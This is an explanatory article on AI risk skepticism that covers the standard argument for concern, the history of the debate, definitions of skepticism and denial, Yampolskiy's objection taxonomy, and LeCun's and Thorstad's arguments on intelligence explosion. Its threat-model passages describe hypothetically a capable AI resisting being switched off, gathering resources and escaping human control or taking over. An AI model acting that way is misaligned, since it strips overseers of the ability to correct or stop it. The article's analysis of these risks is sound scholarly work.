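# AI Risk Skepticism Among Researchers and the Comparison with Climate Skepticism

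## What the skeptics doubt, and how the dispute began

AI risk skepticism is doubt that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as doubt about the threat models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the belief that the risks they describe are unfounded. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could come to do serious harm. Well-known AI researchers stand on both sides. Field's two extremes are Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who estimates a 99 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Field also compares AI risk skepticism to the skepticism about climate science that delayed climate policy, but grants that undue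 alarm about AI would do harm too. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what the skeptics doubt, which varies among them.

### The argument in five claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Survey answers vary with the definition used. Field asked about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary professional. Superintelligence is more capable still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

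Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because somebody has to specify the intention and can get it wrong. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the danger to this kind of mistake, arguing that if people deploy an optimizer more intelligent than themselves, a badly chosen objective may have unpredictable and irreversible effects. Their argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malevolent.

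Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Suppose one system aims to cure a disease and another aims to raise a company's profits. Neither can succeed once someone switches it off, and both would do better with more money and computing power. So a capable planner might try to stay on and gather resources even though nobody gave it those goals. Catastrophic risk covers harm on a very large scale, and existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

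The standard argument for concern puts these ideas together in five claims:

1. People will build AI able to cause a catastrophe within a period that matters.
2. It will pursue goals of its own.
3. People will fail to align it or stop it.
4. The result will be catastrophic.
5. The problem deserves priority now.

A skeptic may reject any one of these claims. Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than thirty objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*, and most of them dispute one of the claims. Someone who sees no path from current AI to AGI denies claim 1. Some skeptics deny claim 2 by arguing that AI can be just a tool, or that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. Those who say "We can always just turn it off" deny claim 3. Others deny claim 4 by arguing that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone. A few would let the smarter beings win, because they accept that AI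 would defeat humans but deny that this would be a loss.

Claim 5 concerns what to do, so a person could accept the other four and still think that something else should come first. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie raise this objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the damage AI can do to society today.

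Yampolskiy quotes a more general objection from Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society. Shermer argues that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps, and that the failure of any step breaks the sequence. For illustration, if each of claims 1 to 4 has a 90 percent probability given that the earlier claims hold, the chance of catastrophe is $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent. At 50 percent each it is about 6 percent, and at 10 percent each it is one in ten thousand. So people who differ moderately about each step can disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. But even a 6 percent chance is a reason to worry. To dismiss the argument on probability alone, a skeptic has to be nearly certain that one step fails, or find several steps that are each unlikely.

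The five claims also omit the possibility that someone could design a dangerous AI on purpose, which Yampolskiy considers the strongest argument against the skeptics. His argument doesn't depend on claim 2, since the harmful goal is the designer's. A skeptic who doubts claim 1 or claim 4 can still answer him, because a malicious designer also needs a machine capable of the harm.

### Early doubts about thinking machines

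Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the fear of AI to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. They add that academics wrote little about this fear for many years.

Turing (1950) gave an early and careful response to doubts about intelligent machines, which he did not share. He answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think, ranging from theology to extrasensory perception. Nearly all of them concern what machines can do, so they bear on claim 1. In one family of objections, people accept everything that machines have done so far but insist that no machine will ever do some particular thing, such as fall in love, tell right from wrong or do something really new. Turing thought that this confidence came from induction. People had seen thousands of machines,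 each built for a very limited purpose, and concluded that machines in general must be like that.

Two of Turing's replies concern more than what machines can do. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. That second remark is an early reason to take claim 3 seriously. The other reply addresses what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot think. Turing thought this called for consolation rather than refutation. He suspected it was strongest among intellectuals, who base their belief in human superiority on the power of thought.

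Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. But a year later he went further, writing that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under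 control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. The paper's abstract opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not calling for caution. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes the passage on the explosion in *Technological Singularity* and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

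In the same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked claim 1 at length. The RAND Corporation, a research organization where his brother worked, had recruited him to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulty in every area he examined. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years, and Dreyfus called the result the field's most unequivocal failure.

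He argued that this kept happening because people rely on abilities that no one could write into a program for a digital computer: an awareness of things at the edge of attention, a sense of what is essential in a situation, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He distinguished four types of intelligent activity, two of which depended on these abilities. He thought progress on those two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

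Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously. Its two arguments have fared differently. Dreyfus was right that the forecasts were much too early. But a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and computers now translate routinely. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust timetables, but a much weaker reason to think that something will never happen.

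Funders also lost patience, and after the Lighthill report of 1973 the British Science Research Council slashed its support for AI. The field went through lulls, which researchers call AI winters, in the 1970s and from the mid-to-late 1980s into the early 1990s. These lulls turned most of the field towards narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and left many researchers wary of grand predictions.

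### From the 2009 panel to the 2023 statement

By 2008 the most dramatic forecasts about AI came from futurists outside the field, such as Ray Kurzweil, who wrote of a coming "singularity". Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of researchers to consider these forecasts. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

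Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, reported its outcome in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The participants were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, which amounts to doubting claims 1 and 3. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs also played down the parallel with the biologists of 1975. The biologists had faced fast developments and a recent moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

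Yet the panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. Yampolskiy quotes the panel as an example of skepticism, but his quotation ends one sentence before this part. The interim report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, although it doesn't count their opinions. It gives little argument for the skeptical ones, so it is poor evidence on whether the researchers were right.

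About five years later, the panel's co-chair, Selman, recalled in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings too alarmist. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers could at last connect their planning and reasoning methods to systems that "see" and "hear". Neural networks had made this possible, using core ideas from the mid-1980s with several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. The field had not predicted this, and many researchers had abandoned the approach. However, Selman saw no consensus on what to do about human-level AI.

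Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, remained skeptical. In March 2016 the AAAI sent its fellows a one-question survey on his behalf, asking when, if ever, we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent "never". Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

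Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Etzioni had drawn his conclusion about the threat by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

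They were right on the narrow point, because Etzioni's data concern claim 1, and an arrival date does not show whether a system would escape control or do harm. Their own figure also needs care, because it combines outcomes that are merely bad on balance with existential catastrophe. Etzioni could fairly have argued, more modestly, that nearer problems deserve more attention when over 90 percent of respondents expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never to arrive. That is an argument against claim 5, and it is weaker if preparation takes decades. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still held that scientists should judge the risk by data, and left the rest to be settled over time.

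Seven years later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, signed. The statement asserts claim 5 and assumes that the danger is real, but gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people with different views of claims 1 to 4 could sign it. The signatures made clear that the worry was not confined to outsiders. They did not show that it was correct, just as the 2009 panel had not shown that it was wrong.

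The dispute is still open in late 2026. Nobody has built a superintelligence to test claims 2 to 4 on, so both sides argue from theory and from the behavior of less capable systems. Part of the argument is now about how fast companies should build AI, the subject of the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier".

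## Skepticism, denial and low priority: what the words mean

People apply the word "skeptic" to a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, to one who thinks nobody can estimate it, and to one who accepts the danger but would spend the money on something else. These people disagree with one another as well as with Yampolskiy. The number of skeptics, and whether they resemble climate skeptics, depends on which of these views the word covers.

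### The definitions in use

Field's definition covers both doubt about the threat models and the much stronger belief that the risks are unfounded. Someone who doubts a threat model may still see a 20 percent chance that it will come true, while someone who calls the risks unfounded sees no good reason to worry.

Yampolskiy uses a definition from an earlier paper he co-wrote, in which skeptics dismiss or question the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" about superintelligent AI. They may doubt that the dangers are likely, that the harm would be severe, or that it is practical to spend resources on safety research. Someone who doubts only the value of the research therefore counts as a skeptic, a case that Field's wording doesn't cover.

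Yampolskiy also describes AI risk deniers, a more extreme group who reject any concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. Adapting the language used for climate denial, he defines AI risk denial as rejecting what scientists agree on about the risk, or doubting it without good reason. He adds that many deniers call themselves skeptics, and that denial is often implicit, meaning that a person or research group accepts the science but doesn't act on it. He uses another term, "AI safety skeptic", for someone who accepts the risk and doubts that anyone can make AI safe, at least in practice. Such people are among the most worried about AI, and Yampolskiy, with his estimate of 99 percent, seems to be one of them.

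In *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, and Yampolskiy distinguish skeptics from deniers by how far their doubt goes. Skeptics accept that AI poses some risk, but doubt its full extent and want more research. Deniers dismiss the dangers or hold that the benefits far outweigh them. The 2021 distinction depended instead on whether the doubt concerned existing or future systems.

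Two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI have their own definitions. The EA Forum's *AI skepticism* page defines it as skepticism about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. The Alignment Forum entry is broader in one way, because it includes the belief that the risks are "overstated or misunderstood", but it covers only direct dangers from the behavior of AI systems themselves.

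"Skeptic" can also have a meaning that has little to do with catastrophe. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches identifies as a skeptic because they believe AI is fragile and nowhere near outsmarting humanity. Someone could doubt AI's abilities in this way and still fear the harm that fragile systems do when people rely on them. The artist also reports that people who raise such concerns in policy conversations apologize for sounding like skeptics, so the word already carries some stigma even when nobody says "denier".

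All these definitions sort people by what they believe or how they act on it. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, sorts skepticism by its purpose, and Yampolskiy adopts his distinction. Intellectual skepticism aims at better understanding. Politicized skepticism has some other aim, and Baum was concerned in 2018 that it could become a political tool. For example, "superintelligence is centuries away" can be intellectual skepticism when a professor says it and politicized skepticism when a lobbyist does, though the speaker's purpose doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Applying the distinction requires evidence about the speaker's motives, which outsiders rarely have.

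### Four attitudes under one word

The simplest attitude is to weigh the arguments and conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who thinks this can still be quite concerned. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, for example, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible because "overstated" compares the risk with what other people say about it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent can think that Yampolskiy's 99 percent overstates it.

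Someone who suspends judgment, by contrast, declines to give any probability, even 50 percent, because they think the evidence doesn't support an estimate. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who finds the future too uncertain for such worries to be useful and prefers clearly defined problems. They make a similar point themselves when they tell a skeptic, who sees no evidence that a superintelligence would wish to harm us, that neither side has evidence because no superintelligence exists. But they conclude that people should take precautions, whereas Ng concludes that people should work on something else. The two sides differ on the burden of proof. Yampolskiy says developers must show that their systems are safe, while anyone who would rather wait expects the people predicting harm to prove their case.

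Some people reject one threat model and keep others. A researcher may find the intelligence explosion implausible and still expect somebody to design a dangerous AI on purpose. How much her overall estimate falls depends on the risk from the threat models she still accepts. Suppose three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5 percent chance. The total risk is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14 percent. If she becomes certain that one route is impossible, it falls to $1 - 0.95^2$, or just under 10 percent. But if that route had carried nearly all the risk, little would remain. It therefore matters whether a critic of Bostrom's argument has refuted one scenario or an assumption that all the scenarios share.

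Finally, a person can accept that the risk is real and still give it low priority, because priority depends on what the work would achieve as well as on the size of the risk. For example, one person might see a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and think that safety research would remove a tenth of it, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Another might see a 10 percent chance but think that research would remove only a thousandth of it, or 0.01 points. The second person has a tenth as much reason to fund the research, even though he thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely. A questionnaire that covered only probability would wrongly suggest that he has more reason to fund it.

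### Where the definitions disagree

Whether a researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent and wants safety work funded is a skeptic depends on the definition. She is Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's model skeptic, because she accepts some risk and asks for research. She is also a skeptic for Field, if thinking a threat model improbable amounts to doubting it. Under the EA Forum definition she arguably isn't one, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is a catastrophic risk. Yampolskiy's 2021 definition covers doubt about how likely the dangers are, but he names no probability on which the safety community agrees, so it is impossible to tell whether her estimate contradicts the consensus.

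A second researcher fears slow social harm, such as mass unemployment or the erosion of privacy, but not rogue AI. She is a skeptic by the Alignment Forum's definition, which concerns only what the systems themselves do. She is also a skeptic by Field's definition if she rejects the AGI threat models. Yampolskiy includes short-term harms such as discrimination in "AI risk", so by his definition she can be a skeptic about superintelligence but not a denier. Under the EA Forum definition, her classification depends on how bad she thinks the slow harm could get. If she expects it to add up to a catastrophe, she accepts the conclusion that skeptics doubt, though not because she fears rogue AI.

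People who would welcome replacement by machines accept every step of the threat model and like the outcome, so for Field they don't seem to be skeptics. Yampolskiy nevertheless lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the skeptics' objections, while granting that people who hold this view don't deny the risk to humanity. He names the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. No forecast or experiment would change these people's minds, because they disagree about what is worth preserving. Counting them with those who expect no takeover mixes a dispute about values with one about facts.

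The hardest case to classify is the executive who puts the risk at 10 percent and keeps building. Neither Field nor the two forums would call him a skeptic, and by the 2023 standard he isn't a denier either, since he doesn't dismiss the danger. But he fits Yampolskiy's description of implicit denial, because he accepts the risk and doesn't act on it. Calling his conduct denial assumes that anyone who really believed the 10 percent figure would stop. He may believe that less careful rivals would get there first if he did, which could be a good reason or an excuse. If he believed the figure in private but said zero in public to avoid regulation, that would be politicized skepticism in Baum's sense, even though he doesn't doubt the risk himself.

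### Yampolskiy's list of objections

Yampolskiy sorts the skeptics' objections into six categories: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. He believes it is the first such taxonomy for AI risk, and he built it on earlier lists by Turing, Baum, Russell and the programmer Maciej Ceglowski. Leaving aside a catch-all entry for "other arguments", it has 35 objections, 13 of them technical. They can also be arranged by which of the five claims in the standard argument they dispute:

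| Claim in dispute | Objections | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI able to cause a catastrophe within a period that matters | It is too far off; there is no obvious path from current AI; AI doesn't exist; superintelligence is impossible; self-improvement is impossible; AI can't generate novel plans | Priorities, technical |
| 2. It will pursue goals of its own | AI can be just a tool; AI can't be conscious; drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in | Technical |
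| 3. People will fail to align it or stop it | Slow progress will leave time to prepare; we can turn it off; we can reprogram it; a capable AI won't make dumb mistakes; developers don't pick AIs at random from all possible minds; superintelligence will be benevolent; we may get lucky; ordinary research will solve the problem; regulation will prevent it | Priorities, technical, ethical, miscellaneous |
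| 4. The result will be catastrophic | AI has no body; superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic; malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans; let the smarter beings win | Technical, ethical |
| 5. The problem deserves priority now | Today's AI problems come first; something else is more important; safety work can't be done yet; AI can't be made safe; safety work slows research; better to keep quiet | Priorities, AI safety, biased |
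| None directly | Doubts about particular risks, particular safety methods or research on impossibility results; safety researchers don't write code; most AI researchers aren't worried; distaste for media coverage; heads in the sand | AI safety, biased |

Some objections fit in more than one row. "Too far" uses claim 1 to support claim 5: superintelligence is centuries away, so work on it now is a waste. Yampolskiy classifies it under priorities and disputes the inference, replying that safety may take even longer to develop than superintelligence. That reply works against someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years, but not against someone who thinks it is impossible.

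The "technical" category groups objections by subject, while the "biased" category groups them by a supposed fault in the objector's thinking. Under "biased", Yampolskiy includes the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, which is an appeal to expert opinion and might be good or bad evidence. He also includes developers' fear that safety work will make them less competitive. Developers have an obvious interest in saying this, but it may still be true.

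One odd objection on the list is "AI can't be safe", the claim that safety research is wasted effort because parts of the problem are impossible to solve. Yampolskiy cites three publications for such impossibility results, two of them his own. People can raise this objection because they are more alarmed than most safety researchers, so counting objections is a poor way to measure how relaxed people are.

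He also quotes a simpler scheme from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which sorts the objections Russell hears when he presents the risk to technical audiences into three kinds. Some people say that it can't be a real problem, which Russell calls denial. Others accept that the problem is real but say that we shouldn't try to solve it, which he calls deflection. The rest offer an instant solution. Denial corresponds roughly to disputing claims 1, 2 and 4, deflection to disputing claim 5, and offering an instant solution to disputing claim 3. Russell allows that some of the reasons for denial are substantial. His definition doesn't require prior agreement among scientists, whereas Yampolskiy's does.

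### The problem with "denial"

A denier is someone who refuses to accept something established. Yampolskiy thinks that denial of AI risk could do the kind of damage that climate denial has done, so he has to say what is established. He points to open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centers. By his own summary, the people behind them agree that it is important to devote resources to making AI safe, which is a version of claim 5. A researcher who doubts that a superintelligence would escape control, but is happy to see the question studied, does not contradict that claim.

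Elsewhere in the paper, "consensus" means agreement within the AI safety community. People often join that community because its arguments persuaded them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are right. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy relay a version of this point themselves. Only people convinced by the first arguments stay to hear the deeper ones, so believers can feel secure in knowing that almost everyone who has studied the matter agrees with them. They suggest that this filter may explain why so many weak skeptical arguments circulate.

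A larger problem is that Yampolskiy rejects expert agreement as evidence when it goes against him. He answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that it misrepresents their views and is also irrelevant, because two and two would not make five even if every mathematician believed it. In his conclusion, he says that facts are not subject to a vote, cites continental drift as a case where most scientists were wrong, and says that AI safety began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical. If the skepticism of that majority proves nothing, it is hard to see how the agreement of a smaller group can turn doubters into deniers. He also repeats Baum's advice to "redouble efforts to build scientific consensus on superintelligence", which suggests that there was no consensus yet.

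These positions can be partly reconciled. Agreement among people who have tested a question is evidence about it, even though a vote doesn't make anything true. Yampolskiy also discounts the majority on the grounds that skill in building AI is not expertise in its safety. That is a fair point, but it leaves the judgment to safety researchers, which brings back the problem of who becomes a safety researcher.

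His best reply is that he limits what counts as denial. He writes that denying the risk from existing systems is "pure denialism", but that doubt about future superintelligent ones is reasonably called skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. This distinction is sensible, because people can observe discrimination by today's software, and someone who insists that it never happens is rejecting evidence whatever the experts think. But it also means that the label "denier" no longer applies in the main dispute, since nearly everyone who argues about AGI is arguing about whether future systems would be dangerous.

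Yampolskiy breaks the rule straight after introducing deniers, when he gives the 2009 AAAI panel as an example even though its doubts concerned future systems. Later he proposes rewriting the panel's advice on public outreach to reduce "AI risk denialism". But he makes concessions that people accused of denial seldom hear. He calls skepticism about predicted events intellectually defensible, admits that he would benefit if his field flourished, and suggests that impartial scientists from outside the field should judge the evidence.

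Critics of the safety community appeal to consensus too. Noema's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* holds that the story of a hostile superintelligence has very little to do with any scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". If so, there is good reason not to call doubters deniers. The story could still be true, since powerful people can be right about a danger.

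### Sorting objections by their mistakes

The 2023 survey goes further than the 2021 taxonomy by categorizing objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". In it, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy coin the term "negative anthropocentricism" for the belief that only humans, and never machines, can have certain abilities. The scheme assumes that every objection contains a mistake, which the survey would have to show, and it has no category for a skeptical argument that turns out to be right.

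Some of the mistakes are real. One heading covers people who say we needn't worry because we don't understand intelligence. That is a bad inference, because not knowing how something works is no evidence that it is safe. But the same heading includes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares designing safety mechanisms for AGI now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He is making a different argument, that the work is futile while we know so little. This may be wrong, but it needs a different answer. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI systems already exist and people can study them, but the label adds nothing to that answer.

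Another heading, "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future", covers skeptics who expect AI to develop as earlier technologies did. The main reply is that AI is progressing at an unprecedented and sometimes exponential rate. That is also a prediction from history, based on a shorter period. It may be the better prediction, but in that case the skeptics' mistake was choosing the wrong trend rather than relying on history.

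The two authors are inconsistent about skeptics' motives. In the introduction, they say the survey will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later, they say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda, and invite readers to consider that question about both sides.

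## Doubts that AI able to cause a catastrophe will be built soon, or at all

Some people think that no machine could ever match human intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites several philosophers with such doubts, including J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the human mind cannot be a machine. Even if Lucas was right, claim 1 could still be true, because a system that could design pathogens or take over computer networks could cause a catastrophe without having everything a mind has.

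Most current arguments against claim 1 are about pace. A skeptic may think that today's methods will not produce general intelligence, or that AI's ability to improve itself will run into diminishing returns. Others accept rapid progress in the laboratory but expect the effects to reach society slowly enough for people to adapt.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, learn mainly from huge amounts of text. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers an April 2026 lecture in which he argued that people mistake LLMs' skill with language for intelligence, when these systems are helpless in the physical world. In his view, they lack a world model, a system that predicts how an imagined action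 would change the current state of the world. A machine with a world model could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun thinks it would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which LLM developers tend to ignore. He said that, at the very best, we might be convinced within five years that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun's objection is to LLMs as a method, and he is working on a different one. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. If it succeeds, its work could make claim 1 true. LeCun has a commercial interest in LLMs falling short, and LLM companies have one in LLMs succeeding, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence.

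He made a weaker version of this claim in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, saying that people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Besides scaling up LLMs, developers now train them with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and learns from the results. If an LLM trained this way reached human level, it would refute his stronger view that the LLM approach is essentially a dead end without contradicting his 2025 statement.

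LeCun supports his forecast by saying that for 70 years AI has always been much harder than people thought. Simon's overoptimistic forecasts of 1957 fit that pattern, but machine perception doesn't, because it began to work after many researchers had abandoned neural networks.

Evidence from 2026 supports LeCun on some of the weaknesses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) summarizes the tests that developers published with recent models. The models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours on optimization problems in AI research, but they did badly on complex debugging. These are all computer tasks, so they provide little evidence about the physical world, but some threat models involve only computers. LeCun himself warned in the lecture that systems which act without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous", so he doesn't think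 a machine has to be very intelligent to do harm.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Good's intelligence explosion matters to claim 1 because it would shorten the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that self-improving AI would then improve faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence.

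Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved by US regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but this took vastly more people and money because research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from who is studying it.

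The chip example can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. Capacity kept growing exponentially for four decades because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the harder problems. An AI that can do research adds to that effort, which is how the explosion is supposed to happen. Diminishing returns alone don't rule it out, because it depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

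Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, where exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance. However, whether gains are linear depends on how performance is measured. In chess, a steady rise in a player's rating means roughly exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent.

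Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. This time horizon has been doubling every few months, but he could reply that completing a task twice as long doesn't take twice the intelligence.

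Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is more successful. Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and gave the example of Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but designed a computer. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the gains would stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement.

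But claim 1 doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for the singularity hypothesis. Twenty years is still soon enough to matter. His paper is therefore a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence within months of human-level AI, but a weaker one to someone who expects it within a few decades.

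### A small model of self-improvement

A simple model illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Let $E$ be the total research effort so far and $A$ the capability it has produced, with $A = E^r$, so that doubling the effort doubles capability $r$ times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability.

To double $A$, the total effort $E$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last. But research now goes twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

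$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings (an increase of about a thousandfold) take the following times:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At $r = 2$, the model predicts infinite capability after about 3.4 years, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Growth slows when $r$ is below 1, but at $r = 0.8$ capability still increases a thousandfold in 25 years, even without the extra chips and staff that companies add every year. A skeptic who showed that $r$ was below 1 would therefore refute the explosion but not claim 1.

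### What researchers know about r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers associated with the institute Epoch AI, estimated $r$ for AI software, where capability means how efficiently an algorithm uses computing power. They first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were above 1, but uncertain enough that values below 1 were also plausible.

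They also tried a method that doesn't count papers. If progress is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated that efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, while OpenAI's computing power grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, which makes combined input growth about 1.15 and $r$ about 0.96. That is so close to the threshold that a small error in any of these figures could move $r$ to the other side.

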